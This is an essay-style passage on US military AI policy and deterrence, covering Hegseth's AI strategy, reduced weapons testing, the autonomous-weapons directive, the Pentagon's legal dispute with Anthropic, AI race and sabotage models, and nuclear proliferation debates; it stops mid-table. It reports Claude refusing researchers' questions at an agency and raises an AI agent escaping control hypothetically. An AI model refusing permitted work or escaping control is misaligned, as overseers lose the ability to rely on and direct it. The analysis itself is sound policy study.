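The Trump administration has tried to speed up military adoption directly. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, issued Hegseth's AI strategy, which orders the military to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. In it, Hegseth claims that slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment", but he gives no estimate of either risk.

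The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

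Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is mostly fair, since Hegseth made "deployment velocity" a focus of the monthly progress reports. But he also ordered measures of how much each system helps with a mission, and said future funding would depend mainly on those measures and on how much people use the system. If soldiers keep using a system, that is presumably some evidence that it works, though they can also like a system that gets things wrong.

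The Pentagon now has fewer independent weapons testers. In a memo of 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would check whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. The services still run their own tests, but they have an interest in their programmes doing well.

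Project Agincourt's leaders promised a different kind of check in a letter of 19 October 2026. They wrote that exercises, competitions and combat performance would determine which systems survive, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Such trials with real units can reveal more than a laboratory report. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The people whose job is to get drones to troops quickly would then also judge whether the drones are ready.

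The Pentagon has also tightened some rules. Since 8 September 2026, its developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) updates the department's main rule on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It sets testing requirements, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts behaving in unintended ways. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

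In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had 90 days to do so. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the instruction as a requirement to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, with a new review every year. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

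A rewrite could loosen the directive or make it clearer. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives an example of the trouble this vagueness causes. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks individually, and whether the commander would be responsible if they hit the wrong vehicles.

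A commander who can't answer those questions may keep the drones on the ground, so a clearer rule could speed up their use and make it safer. Senator Ruben Gallego, who worries that the Pentagon is rushing, asked Hegseth how the military would protect its own troops from accidental attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Office of Senator Gallego says he also asked whether adversaries might deliberately provoke an accident so that allies withdraw permission to use their bases and airspace. American threats in Asia and Europe rely on those bases, so one bad accident could weaken deterrence more than the new weapons strengthen it.

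### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In his strategy, Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid legal uses. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The military had already been using Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems, reportedly including in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays an Al Jazeera report.

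In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon keep the company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic sued over both designations. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

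The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic intended harm. The dissenting judge thought that law also required hostile intent.

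The government's strongest point is that it may not be able to rely on Claude. It showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If a model refuses in the middle of an operation, people may die. A rival might also doubt a threat if a private company could veto it.

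Anthropic also argues that today's AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The evidence for the government's fear is weaker than it first appears. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, both of which would apply to almost any AI supplier.

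Both sides could be right about reliability. A threat is less believable if the model behind it might refuse a legitimate order or attack the wrong target, and a buyer can test for both faults. But tests can't settle who should decide what the model is used for. That question is about a state's control over its suppliers, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to make military decisions. The government could have upheld that principle by buying from another developer, without also telling its contractors to avoid Anthropic. Instead, it cut its forces off from one of the leading developers, which works against the aim of always having the latest models.

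Anthropic's limits were contract terms, not legal duties, so the dispute is not strictly about deregulation. But if suppliers can't set limits, only the law and the Pentagon's own rules remain, so the contents of Directive 3000.09 matter more. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

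### Practice and mass against reliability

The best argument for fielding weapons quickly is that armed forces learn by using them. Soldiers who have flown a mediocre drone for two years will probably beat soldiers who have just received an excellent one. Large numbers of cheap drones also help, because an enemy that shoots them down with expensive missiles spends more than the drones cost.

Ukraine's experience supports this argument. In 2023 its government simplified the approval of new drones and let manufacturers earn up to 25% profit on state orders. Officials put output at more than two million drones in 2024. Speed mattered because new weapons quickly became less effective, and a military that took two years to approve each change could not have kept up. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the American Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery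 shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when it first arrived in Ukraine. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut the rate to 6%.

But Ukraine is at war, and its soldiers find out within days when something doesn't work. A force meant to deter a war can't discover its faults in battle, so it depends on tests and exercises. The US Navy learned this in the Second World War with its Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever tested with a live warhead, partly to save money. The torpedoes ran too deep, and many exploded early or not at all. The navy needed almost two years of war to find and fix the faults. Ukraine's experience therefore supports faster feedback and quicker approval of changes, but not less testing in peacetime.

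The earlier model of deterrence shows how mass and reliability trade off. Let $r$ be the chance that the weapons work, as the attacker estimates it. The attack looks worthwhile if

$$pV > q\,r\,C$$

With $V = 100$, $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.8$ and $C = 80$, perfectly reliable weapons ($r = 1$) deter the attack, because the expected loss of 64 exceeds the expected gain of 60. If $r$ falls to 0.9, the expected loss falls to 57.6 and the attack goes ahead. A slightly larger force, with $C = 84$, brings the expected loss back above 60. But if $r$ falls to 0.5, $C$ has to exceed 150, nearly twice the original force.

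So Hegseth could be right about small faults. If one drone in ten crashes for random reasons, sending more drones solves the problem. But a software fault is in every copy, so an enemy who finds a signal that confuses one drone can use it against thousands at once, and buying more of them won't help. Faults that neither state has discovered yet don't weaken deterrence, but they may make the leading state overconfident in a crisis.

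### What the rival believes

Even if the weapons work, AI makes it harder to make a clear threat. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) argues that AI has no single effect on deterrence because "AI" and "deterrence" each cover too many different things. She expects most of AI's military qualities to help deterrence in one way and hurt it in another.

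AI's speed and autonomy could make punishment more certain, because a rival would have less chance of stopping it. AI could also reduce the misunderstandings that lead to war by improving the analysis of intelligence, provided the algorithms are reliable. But states can't easily prove what their AI can do. A government can parade a missile or test it in public, while an AI system's abilities are in software that even its developers don't fully understand. Showing the software to a rival might also teach the rival how to beat it. Lonergan thinks this combination makes signalling especially difficult.

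AI could give a military a huge advantage by helping it find hidden forces such as missile submarines, but it could also help the other side deceive it with better decoys and fake sensor data. The Modern War Institute expects any decisive lead in this contest to be short and hard to measure. It advises American officials to be careful with talk of AI wonder weapons, because such talk could encourage China and Russia to build more nuclear arms.

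Lonergan's most important doubt is about assurance, Schelling's condition that the target must expect to be safe if it holds back. If a government hands decisions to AI agents, a rival may fear that the agents will attack no matter what it does, or that nobody could stop them in time. Faster and more autonomous weapons could then make a threat more frightening but less effective. A public rule that people must be able to stop a weapon, such as the one in the 2023 directive, gives a rival some reason to believe it will be safe if it holds back. If the Pentagon dropped that rule to gain speed, it could lose some deterrence even if every weapon worked.

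## How rivals respond to a bid for dominance

The case for deregulation depends on rivals not responding in ways that cancel its benefits. A rival's response depends on what it believes about the leading state, and it may see hostile intent in a state that only wants to protect itself.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard account of this problem, observes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, while a state that makes itself safer often makes others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid German ports and seize German colonies, whether or not Britain meant to. When Germany built its own fleet, the British thought it was meant for use against them.

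This can happen even when both governments want to keep things as they are, because leaders can't bind their successors and each side knows it.

Jervis also quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. The memo compared three outcomes. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would spend a lot of money and be no better off. It followed that Britain should build. Jervis notes that the memo never mentioned a fourth outcome, in which neither side built. Arguments for racing China in AI often leave out the same possibility.

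According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. It is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

AI does badly on the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them and attackers exploit them. Satellite photos of a data centre can't show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a cyberweapon.

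Whether states admit arms inspectors depends on what else the inspectors would see. The 1922 naval treaty needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a battleship's guns and armour. Nuclear technology was harder to monitor because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. States still accepted inspections, partly because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. American and Soviet negotiators failed to ban anti-satellite weapons because almost any manoeuvrable satellite could be one, and inspecting satellites would have exposed some of both countries' most valuable secrets.

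AI resembles satellites more than reactors in that an inspector with enough access to confirm what a model is for might also learn how a country analyses intelligence or how its companies build their products. A limit on the number of chips in one place would be easier to check than a limit on what the chips do, so countries may be able to agree on the first but not the second.

### A model of a race

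If a rival responds by racing, it may give up safety for speed, and the leader may then do the same. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this process:

1. Each team has a capability $x$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$.
2. It chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is $x - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
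4. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
5. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity.

With $e = 1$, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, each knows the other's, and $e = 1$. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.2. The follower could match that only by taking no precautions, and would then be certain to cause a disaster if it won. So the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose more safety, the follower could overtake it. With a capability gap of 0.9 instead of 0.3, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.9, and the risk would fall to 10%.

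This supports one argument for seeking a lead, since a state that is far ahead can be careful without being overtaken. But the lead has to come from capability, such as better chips or researchers, because a team that gets ahead by cutting safety has already given up the care that the lead was supposed to allow.

Reducing enmity to $e = 0.5$ while keeping the original gap also helps. The leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%, because the follower is less willing to gamble to avoid second place.

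The table averages the risk over all possible capabilities, using the paper's formulas with $\mu = 2$.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But if teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high enough, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. Information raises the risk in all four rows, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is barely ahead.

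### One team under a rule, or both

Armstrong and colleagues did not include regulation in their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose a law requires a safety level of at least 0.6 from the same two teams, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and $e = 1$.

If the law binds only the leader, the leader's best score is 0.9. The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, so the follower wins and the risk of disaster is still about 70%. Supporters of deregulation fear this outcome, and in this example they are right, because the law makes the leader lose without making anyone safer. Repealing it would let the leader win again but leave the risk unchanged.

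If the law binds both teams, the follower's best score is 0.6. The leader can then raise its safety level to almost 0.9 and still win, which cuts the risk to about 10%. The leader becomes safer than the law requires because the follower can no longer threaten its lead by cutting safety.

A law that binds only the leader changes nothing if the minimum safety level it requires is 0.3 or lower, since the leader would choose that level anyway. So the size of the leader's capability lead determines how strict such a law can be before it makes the leader lose the race.

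The model probably overstates how much safety rules hold developers back. In it, each unit of safety reduces capability by a full unit, whereas the safety rules now in force for American developers seem to delay them little. The model also has a single finish line and a winner who takes everything, while AI progress so far has come in steps that followers match within months. In other ways the model understates the danger. For example, it allows only the winner to cause a disaster, although in reality a losing laboratory can also have an accident.

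### What rivals know about each other

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their version, a state with net performance $k_1$ beats a rival with $k_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.3, the stronger state wins 57% of the time if $m = 1$ and 95% if $m = 10$.

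More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners in them raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that can see each other's capabilities take fewer risks than states that know only their own when luck matters a lot, but more risks when luck matters little, as in the older model. In the main example, the effect reverses at $m = 6$.

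Nobody can measure $m$ for AI. Many AI developers expect fast and predictable progress, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that $m$ is high when people expect this. If they are right, public rankings that show Chinese models a few months behind American ones may be adding to the pressure on both sides.

The paper illustrates its results with two Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give in. The Americans believed they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The supposed Soviet lead had provoked the United States instead of deterring it. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, a real and public achievement, also led the United States to speed up,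 and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later.

South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. The paper credits the secrecy, but South Africa's neighbours had no means of building a bomb, so there might have been no race even without the secrecy. These cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they can't show how often it holds.

A rival's hostility may matter more than what it knows. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a state that has fallen behind and must decide whether to use a risky technology before it is safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and his colleagues also found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises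 it when enmity is high. A country that widens its lead while announcing that it wants to dominate may therefore increase the risk.

### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues asked in *To regulate or not* (2019) when rules improve the outcome for the racers as a group. In their model, players who ignore safety procedures move faster than those who follow them, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Players copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread.

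Suppose ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short with one big prize at the end. If the risk of a setback is 20%, a group of reckless players does better than a group of careful ones, because 1.5 × 0.8 is 1.2. If the risk is 50%, the reckless group does worse (1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75), but recklessness still spreads because a reckless player beats a careful one to the prize. Above 78%, players become careful without regulation, so rules have no effect. Regulation therefore improves the outcome only when the risk is between 33% and 78%, and below 33% it slows useful progress.

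These limits depend on how much ignoring safety speeds up development. If it makes development only 1.1 times as fast, the same formulas give a range of 9% to 70%. So the less a rule slows developers down, the lower the risk at which the rule becomes worthwhile.

Han and colleagues also considered long races, in which the gains along the way matter more than the final prize. In these races, careful players do much better without regulation, and under some conditions a government should encourage more risk-taking.

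The model counts only the racers' gains and losses, not harm to people outside the race. Its results still hold when racers share the damage from a setback. A government that also counts the harm a pandemic or blackout would do to the public would want to regulate at lower risks than these.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that doesn't expect to win a race may try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect sabotage. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

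"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival is in danger whether the leading state's AI project goes wrong or succeeds. If the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone may suffer. If it keeps control, it can dictate terms to everyone else. The rival therefore has good reason to disable the project before it is finished. It can begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil training runs without being noticed. If that fails, it can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that it can use missiles.

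The authors believe that the threat of sabotage already exists and could hold back a dangerous project without a treaty. They want governments to make it more stable by stating in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection. They reject a policy of no restrictions on developers, chips or models because they consider it neither credible nor coherent as a security strategy. If they are right, deregulation would make the United States more likely to be sabotaged without bringing it closer to dominance.

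Their argument depends on three premises: rivals can see the bid for dominance coming, sabotage works, and the conflict stays limited.

Rivals can easily find large data centres, and the authors think a single flaw in an office chat program or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a building's size doesn't show how good the model inside is, and a better training method could produce a sudden advance with no new construction. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imagined one.

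The authors compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet probably broke about a thousand of them, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep backup copies of its model and move the work to another site, so an attack may delay it by only weeks. But training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realise for some time that anyone was interfering.

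A rival that uses force to stop a bid for dominance would need to keep the conflict limited. States have bombed the nuclear projects of weaker enemies, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on the soil of a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

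This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises work together. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20% chance that an American project will end in domination or disaster, which they count as a loss of 100, and a 50% chance that sabotage would stop the project. Sabotage then reduces their expected loss by 10. If they expect to lose 20 from American retaliation, they hold back. If they come to see a 60% chance of domination or disaster, sabotage reduces their expected loss by 30, and they go ahead. American officials who talk about dominance raise that estimate without improving any American model.

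Chinese developers also have a reason not to interfere with American laboratories. They learn from American models through distillation and other copying, and they would lose that help if the laboratories stopped work. This reason should weaken if American companies block distillation, or if Chinese leaders come to believe that the next model will be decisive.

### Replies to the sabotage argument

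Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The comparison is indeed weak in an important way, because MAIM requires a state to strike first, at a project that has hurt nobody yet, based on a guess about what the project will become. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which everyone would recognise. If each side fears that the other's sabotage might succeed, both also have reason to hide their work and hurry.

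Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), add that there is no clear point at which an attack would be justified. AI improves gradually, so a rival that waits for proof may act too late.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A threat can deter without being certain, as nuclear threats did in the Cold War. If Chinese sabotage had even a 30% chance of ruining a $100 billion project, investors and officials would take the threat seriously. The threat therefore makes a bid for dominance riskier, but the result may still be unstable, because the uncertainty that makes a developer cautious could also lead its rival to strike too early.

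### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes catastrophes more likely, including nuclear instability, and leaves less time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They therefore reject the description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, which people who favour racing often use. In that game each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, racing against a country that holds back may be worse than holding back as well.

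That would make the situation closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt. Say each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that races alone gets 3, and one that holds back alone gets 1. With these payoffs, each side now prefers to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Trust becomes harder as the harm from being exploited grows. If the side that holds back alone gets −2 instead of 1, the chance that the other side will also hold back has to be above 80% for restraint to be worthwhile. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the main force behind the security dilemma, and he expects states that can survive a betrayal to cooperate more easily. The United States could therefore make restraint less risky through better cyber defences and secure supplies of chips, which would reduce the harm from being exploited without threatening anyone.

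*Against racing to AGI* adds that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. This follows in the stag hunt, because a government that sees its rival speeding up expects less restraint from it and so has more reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the decision makes no difference because the rival was going to race anyway. So the two camps disagree mainly about what the rival wants.

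A shared danger may not be enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit every player, and finds that the players race however large the catastrophe would be. In a simple version, a rival will certainly deploy a dangerous system, so a state faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits, and only the prize affects its choice. But this depends on the rival being certain to deploy and just as reckless. If restraint by one side makes the other even slightly more careful, the catastrophe also affects the choice, and a big enough one outweighs the prize. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

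### Whether restraint invites exploitation

The best evidence for the view that rivals exploit restraint comes from the Cold War. In 1949 and 1950 American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to survive even if the Soviet Union got one first. According to Jervis, supporters warned that a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe "all but certain". Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. In that case, restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union from building the bomb.

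Biological weapons are an even clearer example. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

American restraint therefore did not lead the Soviet Union to show restraint. But the United States was not defeated or coerced as a result, because it still had nuclear weapons and an economy roughly twice the size of the Soviet Union's. Soviet citizens suffered most from the Soviet programme. Many Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were still running their own programme, because the treaty provided no inspections that could have shown otherwise. The case is a strong argument against trusting an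 agreement that nobody can check, but a weaker argument against unilateral restraint by a country secure enough to withstand cheating.

AI may differ in whether a country can recover from being cheated. If the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting control, a country might not recover from being cheated even once. Recovery would be possible if leads stay at a few months and armies take years to adopt new models.

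### What China intends

It is harder to judge whether China would exploit American restraint. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which shows ambition but not an intention to control a superintelligence. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and a year later Xi Jinping objected to any single country dominating the technology.

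China gives up little by making these statements. A country that is behind gains from sharing and from anything that slows the leader, so it would probably make such statements whether or not it planned to race.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. China's approval rules for public AI services show that Beijing will sometimes slow its own industry, but they don't limit which models a laboratory or the army may train. Because the rules protect the government's own authority, Beijing might accept them and still refuse to limit weapons.

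It would be stronger evidence if China limited its largest training runs or let foreigners check them. That it hasn't done either shows little so far, because the United States hasn't offered to do so itself.

### Attempts to slow down together

Scientists have called for a joint halt several times. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the statement. Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to any voluntary moratorium also applies to such a ban. They argue that armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger the halt, and that without a way to check compliance, each side will suspect the other of continuing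 in secret.

In his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps that stop short of a ban: outside evaluators would work inside the leading companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would then cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.

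The first step slows a company only a little and doesn't depend on China. The second is harder because American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so companies would probably want the government's approval. In the race model, such an agreement would work like a rule that binds several teams but not all. American companies could reduce the risk among themselves by no longer cutting corners to beat each other, but only up to the point where a Chinese developer could overtake the best of them.

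An international agreement has to offer something to the country that is behind. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager describe a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian reactors. In their model, such a pact can enforce itself because a follower that cheats loses the leader's help. When the rewards for being first are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. An AI version would require the United States to share some technology with China, the opposite of present US policy on advanced chips.

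The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. A Chinese statement on 26 September called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may reflect a disagreement about whether the talks are mainly about superintelligence or about AI in general.

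As announced, the arrangement limits nothing that either country may build. The incident channel could still help if a failed training run looked like sabotage or an escaped AI agent looked like a deliberate attack, which is the situation that worries critics of MAIM. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 for similar reasons, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Less than two months later they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

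## What happens when dangerous capabilities reach many hands

The governments that signed the 1963 test-ban treaty also hoped to make it harder for other countries to build nuclear weapons. Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that a slow spread would make war less likely, though most people assume that these weapons become more dangerous as more states have them.

### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

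A government can hope to win a conventional war and expects its country to survive even if it loses, but it can't count on surviving a nuclear war. Waltz concluded that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, so a weak state needs only a few warheads that its enemy can't be sure of destroying. He asked whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two bombs might survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. In the notation used earlier, the cost $C$ is so large that the attack isn't worthwhile even when the chance of punishment $q$ is small.

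Waltz also tried to answer the fear that reckless rulers would get the bomb. Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya became cautious when foreign action threatened their hold on power. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," he wrote. He also thought unstable governments would rarely manage to build a bomb, because a nuclear programme takes years of steady technical work.

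Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, replied that military organisations control the weapons and don't always do what is best for the state. In *More Will Be Worse*, he describes how armed forces follow fixed routines, protect their own interests and tend to favour striking first. He thinks stable deterrence requires that nobody starts a preventive war while one side is ahead, that each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and that nobody fires a weapon by accident or without permission. Armed forces can fail to meet these conditions even when the state wants them met.

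Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, tested the argument on India and Pakistan. In the winter of 1986–87, India held an exercise called Brasstacks near the border with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan feared an invasion and put its own forces on alert. Most accounts treat the crisis as a misunderstanding, but Sagan cites an Indian general who wrote in his memoirs that the exercise was a plan to provoke a war and that the prime minister did not know. According to Sagan, the army chief wanted an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. That claim rests largely on what fellow officers said later, so it is not certain.

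India and Pakistan fought for about two months near the Indian town of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The war counts against the claim, made by some who agree with Waltz, that nuclear states never fight each other, and it supports Sagan's view that they can. But Indian forces stayed on their own side of the line that divides Kashmir, and Pakistan eventually promised to withdraw, which supports Waltz's view that nuclear states keep their fighting limited.

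Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) observes that Waltz has to be right about every case, while Sagan has to be right about only one. If each pair of hostile nuclear states had a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, one pair would have about a 40% chance of war over 50 years. Ten such pairs would have a 99% chance of at least one war, assuming their risks are independent. Waltz would say that 1% is far too high, but he too thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly. He counted seven nuclear states 35 years into the nuclear age, and there are nine today.

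### Few attackers, known addresses, something to lose

Waltz's optimism about the spread of nuclear weapons depends on three conditions that he doesn't list together: few actors have the weapons, a victim can probably tell who used them, and whoever used them has something to lose. AI-assisted attacks meet these conditions much less well.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
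|---|---|---|---|
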